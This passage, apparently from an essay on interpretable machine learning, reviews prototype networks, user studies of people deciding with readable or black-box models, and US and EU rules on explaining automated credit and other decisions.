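3. Multiply the similarities by learned weights and add them up for each species.
4. Choose the species with the highest total.

If a sparrow's head scores 3 for similarity with a weight of 1.2, and its throat scores 2 with a weight of 0.8, the two matches add 3.6 + 1.6 = 5.2 points to "clay-coloured sparrow". The user can compare the matching parts side by side.

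In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues tested such networks on 200 bird species. They ranged from slightly more accurate than the ordinary version to 3.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the underlying network. Barnett and colleagues (2021) adapted the design to classify the edges of breast masses on mammograms. These edges help radiologists judge whether a mass is cancerous. Radiologists marked the relevant areas on some of the training images so that the network would learn to compare those areas and not the healthy tissue nearby. The network classified the edges as accurately as a black box trained on the same data.

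A prototype network may match parts of images that don't look similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* by making changes to photographs that people would barely notice, which led the network to match parts that look nothing alike. JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller, could also disturb the matches. A hospital that wanted to rely on a prototype network could compress its own scans slightly and check whether the network still matches them with the same examples.

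## Do people decide better with a model they can read?

In many courts and hospitals, a model gives advice and a person makes the decision. Rudin expects people to make better use of the advice if they can read the model, because they can check it, correct it and combine it with facts it leaves out. Experimenters have tested this by showing some people a readable model and others a black box. For single decisions, readability has helped less than her argument suggests, and in some experiments it made people's decisions worse.

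### Pricing flats with and without the formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the selling prices of New York flats. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions. The models differed only in how many features they used and in whether people saw the formula, which was a weighted sum, or only its result. Some models used two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) and others used all eight.

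The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten flats, those with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new flats, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's output. The reported test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other groups given a model, a large effect.

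People who could read the model were no better at using its predictions. On ordinary flats, their estimates were about as far from the model's as were the estimates of people given an eight-feature black box. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. People with a model did better than people without one, but every group would have done better by copying the model.

The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there are. To test whether people notice the mistakes this can cause, the researchers invented a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction. People who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. The last column, calculated from the test statistics, gives the difference, measured in standard deviations of people's estimates.

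| Experiment | Participants | What was different | How much less people corrected a visible formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every flat before seeing the model | About 0 |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People didn't guess the model's output first | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd layout | About 0 |

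These effects are much smaller than the effect on guessing the model's output, but they count against Rudin's argument. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd layout. They also considered that people who understood the formula had just guessed that the model would give the flat a high price, and that this number may have influenced their own estimate. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and the difference remained, so the guess can't explain all of it. The difference disappeared when people priced the flats first or read a warning, probably because both drew their attention to the flat itself.

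Rudin's example of a judge who has information the model lacks is a version of what psychologists call the broken leg problem. The 2021 version of the flats paper explains that a model may predict very well how often people go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person. Similarly, people with the two-feature formula could see how many bedrooms a flat had and that the model didn't use that number, but this didn't help them correct its predictions. They were laypeople working for a fixed fee of $2.50 or less, though, and a judge might be more careful.

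### Readable models against explained black boxes

The black box in those experiments came with no explanation, but a bank would probably add one. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared interpretable models with black boxes, some of them explained, in a study of 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. The school staff saw models that predicted which students would fail, and the property staff saw models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box (a random forest, with or without SHAP values to explain it). They had to predict the model's output for one case and name the model's most important feature overall.

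On average, Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on either task. In the education survey, these are the numbers who named the most important feature correctly:

| Model | Correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 65 of 83 | 78% |
| Linear regression | 72 of 77 | 94% |
| Black box alone | 60 of 69 | 87% |
| Black box with SHAP | 87 of 91 | 96% |

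The tree did even worse in the housing survey. Most of the 76 answers went to three features, and none of these got more than 30, so at most 39% of people can have been right. Many people picked the feature at the top of the diagram, or one at the bottom, whether or not it mattered most. In both surveys, participants also rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

This result is weaker evidence against interpretable models than it sounds. All participants, including those with the plain black box, saw how important each feature was overall, so they already had the answer to the second task. The tree diagram may only have distracted people from it. A tree is also better suited to explaining individual decisions than to finding the most important feature. A loan officer is more likely to want to know why the model refused a particular applicant, and can follow that applicant's path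 through the tree. Some participants misread the question as one about the individual case, which lowered the scores.

Finding no difference also doesn't prove that there is none. Each person did each task only once per model, and when 96% of answers are right, there is little room for improvement. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* that scoring people's predictions as either right or wrong can hide real differences. They studied programs that play games, where a near miss can show that someone partly understands the program.

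Few experiments seem to have compared an interpretable model with a black box and a surrogate. Even Bell and colleagues used SHAP rather than a surrogate tree or rule list. Recent studies have tended to compare explanations with one another or with no explanation. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compares feature importance, rules and counterfactuals, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which analysts work with different versions of Shapley values or with none. There is therefore little direct evidence on whether a loan officer decides better with a readable model than with a surrogate of about the same size.

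*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) bears on the question indirectly, by measuring how much wrong explanations reduce people's understanding of a model. In the experiment, 200 people in four groups tried to predict a model's outputs using explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Their accuracy was lower than the 100% group's by 6.6 percentage points at 85%, 14.6 at 70% and 16.5 at 55%. The result for 85% was inconclusive, since the true difference could plausibly have been anything from a 15-point loss to a two-point gain.

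This supports Rudin's concern about unfaithful explanations, at least when the explanations are badly wrong. A bank couldn't tell from a surrogate's fidelity score which of these groups its staff resemble.

### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model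 had relied on.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps often showed plainly that something was wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated anyone aged 80 or over as at high risk of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the highlighted areas were outside the lungs.

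With the biased models, heat maps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore can't rule out a useful benefit, but even the top of that range wouldn't make up for the harm. If a share *p* of predictions were as biased as these, AI with heat maps would do more harm than good once

9.1 × *p* > 4.4 × (1 − *p*),

which is when *p* exceeds about 33%. Without heat maps, the threshold is about 20%. A hospital would have to keep the share of biased predictions well below these levels, and it couldn't rely on its clinicians to notice them.

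The study shows that heat maps, a common kind of explanation, did not protect clinicians from a bad black box. This fits Rudin's complaint that such maps explain too little. A written rule such as "if the patient is 80 or over, predict pneumonia" looks easier to question than a bright patch on a collarbone, but the study didn't test this because it included no interpretable model.

Explanations may also add little when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

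### Understanding a model and trusting it

People may understand a model better and still trust it at the wrong times. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes that user studies usually measure one of three things: how well people do the task, whether they know when to trust the model, or how much they say they understand and trust it. A better result on one doesn't always mean a better result on the others. In the first flats experiment, people were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, in the two-feature formula than in the eight-feature black box, but they followed it no more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

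Understanding a model can also make people too ready to overrule it. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at a large fashion company, where employees decide how many of each product to send to each shop. The recommendations for half of the decisions came from a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, and the rest came from a machine-learning model that also used older sales, promotions and holidays (Brown, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*).

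The employees accepted the black box's recommendations more often than the readable model's. Where the two models were about equally good, overruling the readable one led to more empty shelves, lower sales and less revenue. In interviews, employees described inventing stories about why the readable model had made a recommendation, then rejecting the recommendation because of the story. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting".

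But readability wasn't the only difference between the two models. The employees knew that respected coworkers had helped develop and test the black box, and DeStefano and colleagues think this is partly why the employees accepted it. A company could involve staff in building a readable model in the same way. Accepting more advice helps only if the advice is good, and the clinicians with the biased models would have done better to accept less.

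### Single decisions and audits

People can find a readable model's faults when they have a reason to look for them. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained an explainable boosting machine to predict bike hire. They gave it too little data, so it learned some implausible patterns, such as more hire in high winds. They told 42 people that the model was imperfect, showed them its curves, and let them practise on 16 cases with feedback. On new cases, the participants' predictions were off by 99 bikes on average, compared with 121 for the model.

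Participants also had to identify the ranges of each feature where the model was most wrong. They were correct about 33% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. But nobody in this preliminary study used a black box, so the curves may not be why participants did well. People who know that few cyclists go out in a gale could have corrected a black box too, especially after seeing its mistakes in practice.

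Looking for such faults is closer to an auditor's or developer's job than a loan officer's. An auditor examines the whole model, usually with more time, and has to find a fault only once. Suppose a fault causes wrong decisions for 200 of a bank's 10,000 applicants. If loan officers notice it in 20% of those cases, they correct 40 decisions, and they may also overrule the model in other cases where it was right. An auditor who finds the fault before the bank uses the model can prevent all 200 wrong decisions.

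Participants who saw the model's formula did worse at catching its mistake, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that the formula also let them predict that mistake. They could design a flat that would fool the model because they had seen how much the formula added to the predicted price for each bathroom. They say such detailed analysis would have been harder with a black box.

Medicine has other cases like the asthma rule in the pneumonia data. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that used many variables no one had selected beforehand. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. The model could go wrong in a hospital with different visiting habits, and a doctor who saw only a patient's risk score would have no way of knowing that.

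Post-hoc explanations can help auditors too. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends using explanations of the whole model to look for systematic bias, and comparing the main features behind correct and incorrect predictions. An auditor with a readable model doesn't have to check whether an explanation is faithful, but still has to recognise the model's faults.

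Expertise in machine learning doesn't guarantee that people will use interpretability tools well. The 2021 version of the flats paper cites a study by Kaur and others in which data scientists over-trusted and misused two popular tools, one for additive models and one for SHAP values.

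## What must lenders and public bodies explain?

Most loan applicants will never audit the bank's model, so those who are refused learn about the decision mainly from what the law requires the bank to tell them. US lenders had to give reasons for refusals long before they used machine learning, so credit is a good test of whether reasons drawn from a surrogate model are enough.

### The FICO challenge

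The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO) produces the main US consumer credit score. In 2018 it ran a public contest, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, using about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity credit lines. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and explain their model as a whole and its individual predictions.

According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, FICO told entrants in its contest to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin's team had described the instructions more mildly in its entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018). The team wrote that the guidelines asked for explanations such as the importance of each variable, and "did not necessarily ask" for an interpretable model.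 It submitted one anyway and won the FICO Recognition Award.

The model sorts the 23 features into ten groups, called subscales, such as missed payments and length of credit history. Each subscale is a small additive model that gives points for ranges of its features. One subscale has a single feature, an outside estimate of the applicant's risk on which higher numbers are better:

| Outside risk estimate | Points |
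|---|---|
| Below 64 | +1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | +1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | +0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

The model converts each subscale's points into a probability of default, r. It then combines the ten probabilities:

risk = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀),

where b is a constant, the α's are weights, and σ turns the total into a probability. FICO required some features to affect the risk in one direction only, and the team achieved this by forbidding negative weights. Without that constraint, a model might rate someone as riskier for having a longer credit history, and the lender would have to explain this to the applicant.

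In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared the model's accuracy with that of black boxes. They trained the other models twice, once on the original features and once on features divided into ranges like those in the table above.

| Model | Original features | Features cut into ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 73.8% |
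| XGBoost | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| CART (decision tree) | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |

In a comparison run by the additive model's inventors, preparing the data made more difference than the choice between the best models. Preparation raised XGBoost's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, while the additive model led XGBoost by only 0.6 points. Accuracy varied by about two points from one test sample to another, so it is fair to conclude only that the additive model matched the black boxes.

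*AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper on IBM's explanation software, describes another interpretable entry in the contest, which had two rules of three conditions each. It was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. FICO had data scientists read the entrants' explanations and guess what each model would predict, and the two-rule entry won first place for the highest score in this evaluation.

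### One refusal, two main reasons

The online demonstration of the additive model includes a sample applicant, "Demo 1", with a predicted default risk of 95.2%. Missed payments contribute 1.973 to the total inside the formula, and a short credit history contributes 1.947. The other subscales contribute less.

Suppose a bank kept this model secret and explained refusals with a surrogate. The surrogate matches the model exactly, except that it understates the contribution of missed payments by 2%, giving 1.934. Its estimate of the applicant's risk, 95.0%, is almost the same as the model's, but the main reason for refusal becomes the short credit history. An applicant told only that reason might decide to wait a few years, even though the model's main reason was missed payments.

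The bank could avoid this mistake by listing both reasons, but the applicant might still misjudge what they would need to change to get the loan. If missed payments contributed nothing, the risk would fall only to 73%, and if the credit history contributed nothing, it would fall only to 74%. A bank that refused everyone above 50% would still refuse this applicant unless both improved.

Real notices can be hard to use. Chen and colleagues describe a credit agency that praises a customer for using little credit ("The lower the better") and warns the same customer about having too few open accounts. Without the scoring formula, the customer can't tell how to weigh one message against the other.

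### The United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this applies even to lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The law firm Goodwin (2022) read this as requiring "specific and accurate reasons". Another law firm, Cooley, inferred in *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) that a lender may break the law just by using a model whose refusals it can't explain.

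The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau reasoned that even lawful guidance should be withdrawn, and reissued only if it is needed to reduce the burden of compliance. The withdrawal removed an interpretation, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, which are still in force. The bureau amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns these notices.

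The Act requires lenders to give the reasons for a refusal but doesn't specify how to find them. Lenders may therefore use a surrogate, but only when the factors it identifies are the ones that led the model to refuse. For Demo 1, a notice that mentioned only the short credit history would name a real factor but omit the largest one. A notice based on a surrogate would be false if it cited a factor that the model never used.

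These duties don't cover every use of a score. A later CFPB circular in the Federal Register (2024) explains that the Act applies only to creditors, so it gives no right to an explanation to a defendant whom a court scores with COMPAS. The separate Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a notice from anyone, including landlords, employers and insurers, who takes adverse action because of a consumer report.

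In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). A surrogate explanation could hide such a proxy if it attributes the decision to a less suspect feature that correlates with the proxy.

Colorado will add its own duties on 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A complete list of the data helps someone whose file contains a payment wrongly marked as late. But the list doesn't show which entries mattered, and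 the bank could produce the same list for a black box as for an interpretable model.

### The GDPR and the €10 phone contract

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but people can then still ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

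Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, a bought-in credit score counts as an automated decision when a company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract. A bank that almost always follows such a score therefore probably can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign the refusals.

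Rudin wrote in 2019 that it was unclear whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. An Austrian case has since settled part of that question. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, she received information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

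In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the woman who brought the case was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the system. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

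The words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. A surrogate that imitates the outputs by a different method doesn't describe the procedure that the company applied, however high its fidelity. Neither does one kind of summary that Rudin's team offers alongside its own model. One such summary is that the model predicts high risk for all 700 past applicants with a poor outside risk estimate and heavy use of their available credit. This is true, but it isn't how the model calculates the risk.

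However, the ruling does not require an interpretable model. A company can query a black box to find out how different data would have changed the result, and the answer will be true of that black box. Rudin considers such what-if statements insufficient for high-stakes decisions. Conversely, a bank that only published the formula with ten subscales might fail the court's test, because many applicants wouldn't understand it.

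### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a decision isn't fully automated. The right covers most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, a list that includes credit scoring, and applies when someone believes a decision that relies on such a system significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the decision's main elements, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*.

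Article 86 does not mention accuracy or faithfulness. An explanation that gave the wrong main elements would presumably fail, but a bank might correctly argue that "short credit history" was a main element of the Demo 1 refusal. The article also requires an explanation of the decision and the system's role in it, not of how the system calculates its output. A surrogate might therefore satisfy Article 86 more easily than Article 15 of the GDPR.

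The right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation published on EUR-Lex postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems, which are in Chapter III of the Act, to 2 December 2027. The new timetable doesn't mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments don't change the dates of obligations they don't address.

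However, many people may not be able to use the right for years. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Most high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date are also exempt from the amended Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the Act would let a bank keep using its present credit model indefinitely without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR would still apply. But the providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

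### Rudin's two proposals

All these laws concern what a lender tells people about its model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin proposes regulating the choice of model as well.

Rudin's stronger proposal would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling one anyway might count as false advertising. Her definition of a black box includes secret models, so the ban would apply to COMPAS even if its formula is simple. She expects the ban to rule out the sale of models that predict re-arrest, and possibly of credit scores, but admits that too broad a ban could drive companies away from work that benefits society.

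Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem. The public could then judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of interpretability, and the organisation would at least have to try the alternatives.

None of the US federal, Colorado or EU provisions described above contains either proposal. The CFPB's withdrawn circular came closest to a ban, at least as Cooley read it, because a lender might have had to abandon a model it couldn't explain. But that depended on whether the lender could state its reasons, regardless of whether a better model existed.

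### Trade secrets, gaming and proof

A ban would threaten the income that companies earn from secret models. Rudin's team concedes in its contest entry that an interpretable model is usually undesirable "from a business perspective", and wonders whether FICO would want to release one. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and making the model public, which she thinks would appeal to academics and charities. She doesn't say who would pay for this, or for the updates a credit model needs as the economy changes.

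Under the EU court's compromise, a company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The EU court held that the GDPR doesn't allow a general exclusion like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The compromise keeps the model private, so it protects the company's income better than Rudin's plan does, but only the regulator or court can check the explanation against the model.

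Rudin's reply to the worry about gaming depends on the score being well designed, and her team's own model shows how hard that is. The model adds risk if 95% or fewer of an applicant's accounts have always been paid on time. Someone with 19 clean accounts out of 20 is at exactly 95%, and could reach 96% by opening five new ones. The new accounts would also shorten the average age of the person's accounts, which raises their risk in the model, so the trick might not lower their overall risk score. Because the model is readable, its designers can see the loophole and close it. Lenders have never relied on complete secrecy either. FICO, for example, publishes the weights of the five categories in its main score, including 35% for payment history.

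Equal accuracy is hard to prove. A failed search doesn't show that no good interpretable model exists, and Rudin would put the burden on the company, which would be accountable if somebody else found one. She doesn't say how close two models must be to count as equal, and the answer also depends on the measure used. Chen and colleagues report that the algorithm behind the two-rule entry came within 2.1 points of XGBoost's accuracy but ranked applicants much worse, with an AUC of 0.621 compared with 0.800. A yes-or-no model with that accuracy should have an AUC of about 0.71 on such evenly balanced data, so the true gap may be smaller. A bank that only approves or refuses applications might call the two models equal, but a bank that sets interest rates by risk would not.

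A duty to report avoids the need to define equal performance, but a company could satisfy it with a weak attempt at an interpretable model. On the FICO data, a lender could report that a CART tree trained on the original features was 70.2% accurate and that its own XGBoost model, trained on carefully prepared features, reached 73.2%. Both figures would be true, but the public would see a three-point loss in accuracy from interpretability, when the additive model shows no such loss. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to keep companies careful. That worked for FICO's data because anyone could download it and try to build a better model, but a bank can't publish its customers' files.
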